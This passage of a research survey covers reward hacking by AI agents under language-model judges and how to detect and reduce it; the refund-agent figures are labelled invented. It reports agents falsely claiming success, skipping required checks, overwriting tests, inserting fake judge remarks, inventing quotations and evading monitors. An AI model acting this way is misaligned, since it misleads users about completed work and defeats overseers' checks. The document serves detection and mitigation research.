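A developer can also estimate a judge's weights from its ordinary verdicts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did this for 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of short answers. Each judge said which answer it preferred overall, and separately compared the two on 87 qualities such as clarity and correctness. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

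P(judge prefers A) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Each *d* records which answer has more of a quality, each *w* is the weight of that quality, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Weights fitted on separate halves of the data were similar (reliability 0.911 to 0.986), but they differed considerably between judges. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

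To apply this to agents, a developer could replace the 87 qualities with the quality of each stage of the work and of the closing message. Programs or people should rate the stages, because a language-model judge that likes the closing may also rate the early work more highly. Good work and good closings usually occur together, so their weights are hard to separate. The swapped closing messages from step 1 help because they pair good closings with bad work and bad closings with good work.

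The developer should then fit the same regression to verified outcomes and compare the two sets of weights. Some extra weight on late steps can be justified. *STEP* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer is correct from the probability the model gives that answer after each reasoning step, and it found that later steps carry more information. At the very last steps, though, the model tends to be almost certain of its answer even when it is wrong, which limits how useful those steps are. A closing message could have the same weakness if the agent always sounds certain.

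Another possible method reveals the log piece by piece. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses this to find which parts of a trajectory made a particular behaviour more likely. The score of piece *i* is

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*y* | first *i* pieces) − log *p*(*y* | first *i* − 1 pieces)

where *y* is the behaviour. If *y* is instead the judge's verdict of "pass", the scores add up to the total change in the log-probability of a pass. But a judge will probably fail an unfinished episode, so the closing would get credit merely for finishing it. Adding the same neutral closing to every partial log would reduce this problem.

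### Following the policy through training

Once the developer knows what the judge rewards, they should next compare its scores with verified outcomes at regular intervals. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the judge supplied the only reward, and an exact checker hidden from the policy labelled the answers. Every ten training steps, the policy answered each of 100 separate problems twice. The researchers' alarm for exploitation measured the rise in the judge's errors since the start of training, so its initial errors didn't count.

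The same rule would be noisier for agents. The patterns in those experiments were rare at the start, but agents may produce many false successes from the beginning. If the judge already passes false successes in 10% of 200 test episodes, a later change in that rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. A rise of five points, which was enough to trigger the alarm in the mathematics experiments, could easily be due to chance.

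The table shows invented results for a refund agent that handles the same 400 requests at each checkpoint. All the requests call for a refund.

| Training step | Judge's average score | Verified success | Eligibility checked before refund | Failures that claim success | Average words in closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 41% | 78% | 35% | 60 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 46% | 79% | 41% | 72 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 47% | 73% | 62% | 95 |
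| 300 | 0.70 | 46% | 64% | 84% | 118 |

Up to step 100, the agent may be learning the task, although a gain of five points on 400 requests could also be chance. The main warning sign is that after step 100, the judge's score keeps rising and the closings get longer and more confident while verified success stays flat. The agent also runs the eligibility check less often, which suggests that it is neglecting early work as well as failing to improve it.

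In this example, the judge gives successes 0.8, false claims of success 0.7 and admissions of failure 0.2 throughout. The entire rise in average score from 0.59 to 0.70 after step 100 therefore comes from the agent replacing admissions with false claims. If the agent had reached 0.70 by doing the task better, with the same share of false claims among its failures as at step 100, verified success would have risen to about 75%. A developer can do the same calculation with real data by averaging the judge's scores separately for each kind of outcome.

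Length and certainty are the obvious features of a closing to track, but a policy may optimize others. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used a language model to list features that distinguished some rollouts from others, merged the duplicates and scored the training rollouts for each feature. Their 4-billion-parameter model could cheat on programming problems by overwriting the tests. Among its cheating answers, 5% had a block of explanation after the code when no judge checked for cheating, compared with 29% when a judge penalized cheating. The share with labeled, printed test cases rose from 5% to 21%.

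Both features correlated very weakly with lower judge accuracy (about −0.03). Code comments had a stronger correlation (−0.12) but did not become more common. A feature that misleads a judge therefore doesn't always spread, so a developer needs to measure both its effect on the judge and its frequency over time.

Stored advantages can show whether training was already reinforcing confident closings after poor early work before such closings became common. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a more elaborate approach for PPO: estimate each rollout's influence on training, then compare the style of rollouts with positive influence to that of those with negative influence. Using this approach to study agents' closings is a proposal.

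A policy that looks sound at one checkpoint may be about to change. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a probe that gave early warning of reward hacking. The hack rate 20 steps later was 37% for checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high probe scores, and only 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low probe scores. Nobody appears to have tried such a probe on false reports by agents, but the result is a reason to keep measuring after an early checkpoint passes.

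### Checking claims against tool records

To check whether a particular closing message is true, someone has to split it into claims and find the evidence for each, because scores and averages can't establish this. Fixed rules can check some claims. Smyth and colleagues used them to measure which files an agent had read. In an example from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) that a simple rule could catch, an agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. Another agent said it had pushed its changes to a remote repository, although the log had no push command.

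An action that matches a claim is good evidence for it only if both concern the same object, version and conditions. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was deployed and healthy. The health check was real, but it was for an older version of the code, and the new version hadn't started.

Their system, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to make such comparisons claim by claim. On 2,356 labelled claims from 409 reports, 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful, compared with 78.8% when the same model received only a plain question. For example, it flagged a claim that a page had infinite scroll when the page actually had a "Load more" button. It also wrongly flagged an agent's claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but the agent hadn't checked afterwards that it existed.

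*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that helps people trace claims themselves. It runs beside a coding agent and organizes the session in three layers. The lowest contains the recorded messages, tool calls and results. The middle groups these into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output, and the top groups the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result. Labelled links show which evidence supports a claim, which action produced a file and which test checked a change.

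On the refund desk, a reviewer could start from "your refund of $102 is on its way" and follow the links to the payment tool's result. If the closing also said that the agent had confirmed eligibility, the reviewer would look for a link to the eligibility check. A missing link could mean that the agent never ran the check, or that the tool that builds the links missed this one. Fixed rules produce only the lowest layer, and a language model infers the other two layers and the links, so the reviewer has to check the original records before calling a claim false.

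Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph linked its findings to the tables, the plot and an earlier script that had failed and needed repair. In the other, an agent added a function to a software library. Its final message reported one passing test run, but the graph showed that the first run tested the main behaviour and a later run tested a repair for missing inputs. These examples show how a review would work, but they don't measure how often the links are right or test LEDGER on false reports or training data.

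Storing only a summary of each episode would make checking take less computation, but it could remove the evidence. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tested summaries it calls ledgers. One model writes a ledger once, and other models later check it against different rules. A 12-billion-parameter model did at least as well with ledgers as with full trajectories on all eight sets of rules. But ledgers did badly when the evidence was in long tool outputs or the wording of messages, and any fact left out of a ledger is unavailable to every later check. The full log should stay available because final reports depend on such details.

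### Classifiers that flag false success

Checking every claim takes time, so a classifier that needs little compute can help decide which episodes to check first. Advani trained several. The simplest classifiers count the words and word pairs in a text, give less weight to common ones, and pass the result to logistic regression or a set of decision trees. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better on new customer-service tasks.

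The classifiers separated false successes from true ones using the words in the closing messages for τ²-bench and only the sequence of app calls for AppWorld. The table gives the classifiers' AUROC in four tests, which differ in how the training episodes relate to the test episodes.

| Test episodes | τ²-bench, logistic regression | τ²-bench, decision trees | AppWorld, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
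| Random selection | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.972 |
| From a new model | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| On new tasks | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| In a new domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | – |

The scores for new tasks, about 0.83 and 0.95, are the best guide to how well the classifiers will work within a familiar domain. When they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, performance fell to just under 0.70 at best, because much of the useful vocabulary was specific to one domain. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised logistic regression's score to 0.83, but the same examples lowered the decision trees' score from 0.66 to 0.54.

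The AppWorld test was easier than it seems. All 1,879 episodes had failed, and the classifier separated those where the agent claimed success from those where it admitted failure, a distinction already recorded in the agent's status. The agent did act differently in the two groups. For example, when it falsely claimed success, it had tended to read data without changing anything. But the test doesn't show that the classifier can pick out false claims when the agent reports success in every episode.

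Evidence of false success on τ²-bench extends beyond the closing message. A classifier trained on everything except that message reached an AUROC of 0.924 on randomly selected episodes, compared with 0.934 for one trained on the closing message alone. Some of this performance may come from knowledge of the tasks, because random selection can put different episodes of the same task in both the training and test data. A classifier can then learn which requests agents usually fail. A test on new tasks without closing messages would show how much evidence of the false success itself remains.

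### False alarms per 1,000 episodes

Advani reports, as percentages, how many false successes the decision trees find when people review a fixed share of episodes. The counts below apply those percentages to 1,000 τ²-bench episodes, about 70 of them false successes and 930 true ones.

| Episodes flagged | False successes found | False alarms | False successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 |
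| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 |

Flagging 10% of the episodes finds 72% of the false successes, but half of the flags are wrong. A reviewer who picked 100 episodes at random would find about seven false successes.

These rates fit an AUROC of about 0.94, which the classifier reached only on randomly selected episodes. At 0.83, the figure for new tasks, 100 flags would contain about 32 false successes and 68 false alarms, and would miss 38. At 0.70, in a new domain, they would contain about 19. (Both estimates assume that the classifier's scores for true and false successes follow bell curves of equal width.)

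Whether 50 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged episodes. Removing all 100 from a fine-tuning set would discard 50 good examples, about 5% of the total, and reduce the share of false successes from 7% to about 2%. That may be worthwhile, though the remaining false successes would be the ones worded most like real successes. Treating each flag as proof that an agent lied would be wrong half the time.

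Precision also changes as the policy changes. If false successes rose to 300 in 1,000, the cut-off that originally flagged 10% would flag about 216 of them and 38 true successes. A growing number of flags is a useful warning, but the developer still has to verify a sample at each checkpoint to know how many are correct.

Advani's comparison with judges makes the classifier's lead look larger than it is. The best judge found only 13% of false successes when it flagged 10% of episodes, compared with the classifier's 72%. But the reported rates imply that about 45% of the judge's test episodes were false successes, so even a perfect judge flagging 10% of episodes could have found only about 22% of them. AUROC is a fairer comparison and still favours the classifier, which scored 0.83 on new tasks, compared with 0.64 for the judge.

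### Why a classifier can be misleading

Phrases that the labelling rule used to identify false successes on τ²-bench, such as "has been", were also among the classifier's most useful features. True successes didn't have to contain such phrases, so the classifier could gain some accuracy just by detecting them. Removing its top 30 features lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, but more than 1,800 features remained, including many related phrases. A better test would compare false successes only with true successes whose closings match the same rule.

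Wording also differs between models and changes over time. A classifier trained on agents from 2024 reached only 0.73 on the newer τ²-bench episodes. A policy's wording can change within a single training run, so labels from the first checkpoint may soon be out of date.

The rewriting experiment suggests how serious this could be. Of 50 honest failures with rewritten closings, the decision trees rated only 10 as more likely than not to be false successes. The rewrite had turned all 50 into false successes, so the trees were right about those 10 and missed the other 40, although Advani counts the 10 as cases where the rewrite fooled the trees.

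Adding the classifier to the reward would give the policy an incentive to avoid the wording the classifier detects. Wong and colleagues found that models learned to evade even highly accurate monitors that affected their reward. Detectors and verified outcomes set aside to measure the policy should therefore stay out of the reward.

### Telling good writing from ending optimization

Better work also leads to better reports. An agent that solves more requests has more successes to report, and one that has learned to explain itself may write longer messages. Neither change is a fault. Even when the judged score rises and verified success stays flat, the explanation can be harmless: the judge may be rewarding reports that have become clearer and remain true.

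The clearest difference is in what the agent writes after a failure. Suppose that at every checkpoint in the refund example, 95% of successful episodes claim success. At the start, 35% of failed episodes do too, a gap of 60 percentage points. By step 300, 84% of failed episodes claim success and the gap is only 11 points, so the claim is much weaker evidence that the refund went through. An agent that was only learning to write better would keep the gap wide, because it would also get better at reporting failures.

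The developer should compare the same tasks at each checkpoint, since a shift towards harder requests could also change the reports. Verified success may also be flat because the model can't learn the task under any reward, as happened with the smaller model in Haosen Wang's mathematics experiments. A control run that starts from the same weights and trains on verified outcomes would help test for this. If the control agent improves, or keeps making eligibility checks while the judge-trained agent drops them, the judge's reward becomes a much more likely cause.

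An agent can write an honest report even if it neglected early work. If it skips an eligibility check, the reply and the final database can still be correct, so the developer also needs a record of whether the agent performed each required step.

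## Changes to the judge or the reward that have been tested

The most direct way to find out whether a reward causes a behaviour is to train copies of one model under different rewards and keep everything else the same. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did this with logic puzzles in which a 3-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Answering "yes" without a valid proof always earned a small reward, even when the right answer was "no", so the model could bluff. Answering "no" earned a larger reward, but only if the model also gave a complete list of everything that does follow, which a program checked.

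In a control version, the program ignored the list and rewarded "no" answers at random, at the same rate as the starting model's lists had been valid. When training began, an honest "no" therefore earned the same average reward in both versions, slightly less than a bluff. With the real check, honesty fell at first but recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs, whereas it collapsed in all four runs with random rewards. The results differed because only the real check gave more reward as the model's lists improved.

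These were short answers that could be checked exactly. The evidence on agents and their judges is less clear, partly because some researchers tested a new judge without training an agent on its scores.

### Dividing the reward among search rounds

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried to credit each step according to its contribution. Their agents answered questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia for up to 10 rounds, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the reference. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each search round found relevant information that earlier rounds had missed, and whether the agent's reasoning followed from what it had found. A round counted as useful only if it met both criteria. The judge saw the episode only up to that round,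 so a persuasive ending couldn't influence the rating.

In a successful episode with advantage *A*, the useful search rounds share the credit. If two of four search rounds were useful, each gets 2*A* and the other two get nothing, so the average over the search rounds is still *A*. The final answer also gets *A*. In a failed episode, every round gets the same negative advantage, as in plain GRPO.

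On 400 hard questions with four attempts each, the method raised accuracy from 29.88% to 31.38% for an 8-billion-parameter agent and from 21.00% to 22.31% for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. These gains equal 24 and 21 more correct answers in 1,600 attempts, each about one standard error if the attempts were independent. Three softer versions of the weighting scored 29.7% to 30.6% with the larger agent, so some of the best version's lead may be due to chance. The experiment is weak evidence that uniform credit had limited the agents' accuracy.

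The ratings also introduce a bias against double-checking. A search that confirms a fact the agent has already found doesn't count as useful, because it adds nothing new. It gets no credit in successful episodes that contain a useful round and the full penalty in failed ones, so training can almost never reinforce such checks, however much they help. Wang, Xi and colleagues recognize that searches in failed episodes may look redundant but serve as verification, which is one reason they don't rate those episodes. They don't report whether their agents double-checked less after training.

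The choice of criteria seemed to matter too. Accuracy was 29.19% when the judge was given only the question about the reasoning, and 28.56% when it was given only the question about the search results. Both are below plain GRPO, again by small margins. With both questions, the judge's answers matched a human annotator's on 93 of 97 rounds, all from successful episodes.

This method can still leave an early mistake unpunished. A useless search in a successful episode loses its credit but gets no penalty, and a skipped step leaves no round to rate. If the outcome score came from a judge that gives too much weight to the end of the episode, instead of from an exact match, the method would divide an inaccurate score among the rounds.

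### Letting the judge inspect the environment

A judge with tools can check the agent's claims for itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays the agent's actions to restore the files, database or office document as the agent left them, then lets the judge inspect them. For research questions, the judge can search the web. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories.

The judges' F1 scores combine the share of passed episodes that really succeeded with the share of real successes that the judge passed. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, DeepSeek scored higher than every judge without them, including the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. More reasoning helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 76.0 with medium effort but 73.8 with high effort.

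The largest gain was on slide presentations, where GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 45 to 76, though it may not have caught many more false successes. If half the episodes had succeeded, a judge that passed everything would score 67, and a score of 45 would mean missing at least two fifths of the real successes. In that case, some of the improvement must have come from recognizing more of those successes. That is valuable in training, but the share of failures that the judge still passes matters more for false reports, and F1 doesn't isolate it.

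On the refund desk, a judge like this could look up the payment and find that a promised refund had never gone out. It would still miss a skipped eligibility check if the refund was correct anyway, unless it also read the log. Shi and colleagues tested only judges, so the effect on a policy is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for claims about the final state, because better wording can't change a database record. The agent could still try to mislead the judge about which records to examine.

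### Criteria learned from verified outcomes

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, improved the judge's instructions instead of changing what it could access. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a generic rubric and had it judge customer-service episodes from τ-bench whose true outcomes were known. The model then read the cases it had got wrong and proposed a revised rubric. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the outcomes of a separate set of episodes.

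They tested the result on 62 new episodes, of which 10 had succeeded and 52 had failed.

| Judge's instructions | Successes passed | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 2 of 10 | 9 of 52 |
| Generic rubric with four labelled examples | 3 of 10 | 17 of 52 |
| Rubric learned from outcomes | 2 of 10 | 6 of 52 |

The learned rubric reduced false passes by a third, although the paper describes the reduction as about half. In one of the three episodes it corrected, the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded, and the generic judge accepted the claim.

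Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in overall agreement isn't statistically significant, and present the drop in false passes as the real gain. But both results depend on the same three episodes, so the drop is just as uncertain. Six of the eight episodes the new judge passed were actually failures, so an agent trained on its verdicts would still get most of its rewards for failures, at least at first.

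The learned criteria could also cause problems in training. One requires tool use without errors, which could penalize an agent that made a mistake and fixed it. Another requires clear communication, which a polished closing message can satisfy. Because the rubric is learned from outcomes, it is also unlikely to include a safeguard that rarely changes them, such as an eligibility check that most customers would pass.

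### Adding a critic

In *debate* training, a second player argues against the first before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. One Gemini model played both a solver and a critic, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

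Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting remarks written as if they came from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's own written analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't learn to do this, and the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer.

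Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on verified answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas it fell steadily without one. This stability is useful when there are no verified outcomes for deciding when to stop training. Some of it may come from slower training, which would delay exploitation even without a critic. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the solver. Slower training is a less natural explanation for the higher peak.

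Critics can also learn to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut the critic still improved the results with this judge.

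Some simpler changes failed. Agents exploited the judge faster when it compared two solutions side by side than when it scored them one at a time. Requiring numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly, so the more orderly format didn't make solutions easier to judge correctly.

A critic could read the log of an agent's episode and point out, for example, that the agent issued a refund before checking eligibility. A program could confirm that any passage the critic quoted appears in the log. Nobody in this literature seems to have trained agents this way, and Kenton and colleagues asked their judge only about the final answer. A critic would have a reason to report such an error only if the judge's question made it relevant to the verdict.

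### Penalties from a monitor

A developer can also keep the main reward and add a monitor, a second evaluator that checks for cheating and lowers the reward when it finds any. Wong and colleagues tested each monitor design in ten training runs. Simple penalties did little on their programming tasks, where most runs still ended in reward hacking.

The study's most informative comparison used artificial monitors that gave the correct answer except in a randomly chosen 10% or 30% of cases. These did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, but real monitors tend to make the same mistake whenever the same trick is used. This is causal evidence that a judge's predictable bias is a more serious problem than its noise.

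Policies that learned to evade one judge also evaded others. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who holds back a second language model for evaluation may therefore still overestimate the policy.

Even without a monitor, using easier problems reduced the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%. The researchers estimate that, with the 90%-accurate artificial monitor, cheating was worth about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Making honest success more likely widens that gap, which fits the theory that false claims become more attractive as tasks get harder.

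A follow-up experiment combined easier problems with a stronger judge and a lower threshold for raising an alarm. On medical questions, where part of the main reward was for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, such agreement was 23.2 percentage points less common than without a monitor, and performance didn't suffer. On short biographies, where the reward favoured listing many facts, true or not, hacking fell by 86.2 points. Monitors that read the model's internal activations reduced hacking by 22.4 points on the medical questions and 9 points on the biographies.

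The biography task most resembles an agent's final report, because a judge that credits every claim in a closing message gives the agent a similar incentive to add claims. But all three tasks involved single responses from one 4-billion-parameter model. Wong and colleagues also caution that no method removed hacking completely without some loss of performance.

### Rewarding an admission of failure

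OpenAI's training on impossible tasks raises the reward for an honest closing message. Every claim of success on these tasks is false, so the reward doesn't depend on a judge's impression of the work.

How large the reward for admitting failure needs to be depends on how often the judge passes false claims and how sure the agent is that it failed. Suppose that a pass earns 1, an admission of failure earns *a*, and the judge passes 24% of false claims, as in Advani's rewriting experiment. An agent that knows it has failed does better to admit it only if *a* is above 0.24. If the agent is unsure and thinks its chance of success is *s*, claiming success earns *s* + 0.24(1 − *s*) on average. With *a* at 0.5, claiming success earns more whenever *s* is above about 0.34, so an agent that has probably failed may still have an incentive to say that it succeeded.

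Further raising the reward for admitting failure on impossible tasks might teach agents to give up on feasible ones. Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar effect when they trained two small models to decide whether a program was correct. A verdict of "correct" earned a small, certain reward, and a bug report earned a larger one if the model gave an input that exposed the bug. When attempting a bug report on a faulty program was worth three times as much as calling it correct, both models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy, even though a bug report on a correct program could never earn anything.

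OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports that, in conversations representative of ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking, which was trained with the changes. The lower rate is encouraging, but the two models differed in much more than this training, and the monitor counted many kinds of deception. On OpenAI's internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. Those figures may not hold in ordinary traffic, where deception is probably rarer.

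The GPT-5.6 models' results on OverclaimBench look much worse, with misleading reports on 205 of 219 incomplete reviews (93.6%), but they don't measure the effect of the training. Smyth and colleagues had no version of the models without that training to compare, and the reviews, unlike the training tasks, were feasible. The rate might have been even higher without the training.

It is also unclear how much of this training the GPT-5.6 models received. They came out in July 2026, almost a year after GPT-5, and the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only in general terms and does not mention impossible tasks.

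The percentage also leaves out completed reviews. If training made an agent go back and read files it noticed it had skipped, those reviews would become complete and drop out of the calculation, leaving mostly the ones in which the agent hadn't noticed. The share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews could then rise while the total number of misleading reports fell, as happened when Smyth's group required agents to use subagents. To measure the effect of the impossible tasks, OpenAI would need to train two copies of one checkpoint, with and without those tasks, and compare all their reports.

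### Costs and coverage

Contribution-weighted GRPO took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for plain GRPO. Wang, Xi and colleagues describe this as 33% more time, but it is 66% more GPU-hours. Judges with tools need several calls per episode and a working copy of the environment, and Shi and colleagues tested only two models in their main comparison because of the expense. A training program that already gives each rollout its own environment could avoid some of this extra work by letting the judge use that environment before shutting it down.

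| Change | Tested on | Main added cost | Early mistake that leaves the result intact | False closing message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution-weighted GRPO | Trained search agents | 66% more GPU-hours | Withholds credit from poor searches, but misses skipped steps | Not addressed |
| Judge that inspects the environment | Judges of agents | Tool calls and a live environment | Not addressed by the final state alone | Addressed for claims about the final state |
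| Rubric learned from outcomes | Judges of agents | 111 labelled episodes and about 200 judge calls | Only if the mistake predicts failure | Small, uncertain improvement |
| Debate | Models trained on mathematics answers | Critiques and slower training | Possible if the judge's question covers it | Possible, but untested on agents |
| Monitor penalty | Models trained on single responses | An extra evaluation per rollout and some false alarms | Only if the monitor looks for it | Only if the monitor looks for it |
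| Reward for admitting failure | OpenAI's models, without a published controlled comparison | A supply of impossible tasks | Not addressed | Addressed directly |

Inspecting the environment and rewarding admissions complement each other, because inspection makes false claims less likely to pass and the reward gives the agent a better alternative to making them. Removing the closing message improved judges' recognition of false success only slightly. None of these three changes would teach the refund agent to check eligibility before paying.

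The step-checking judge in Mohammadi's tests caught every skipped eligibility check, but no agent has trained on its verdicts. For a known requirement like this one, a developer could use a simple program that withholds the reward if the agent issues the refund before the check. The program would take almost no compute to run, but someone has to write a rule for each safeguard, and an agent could satisfy this rule by calling the eligibility tool and ignoring the result.
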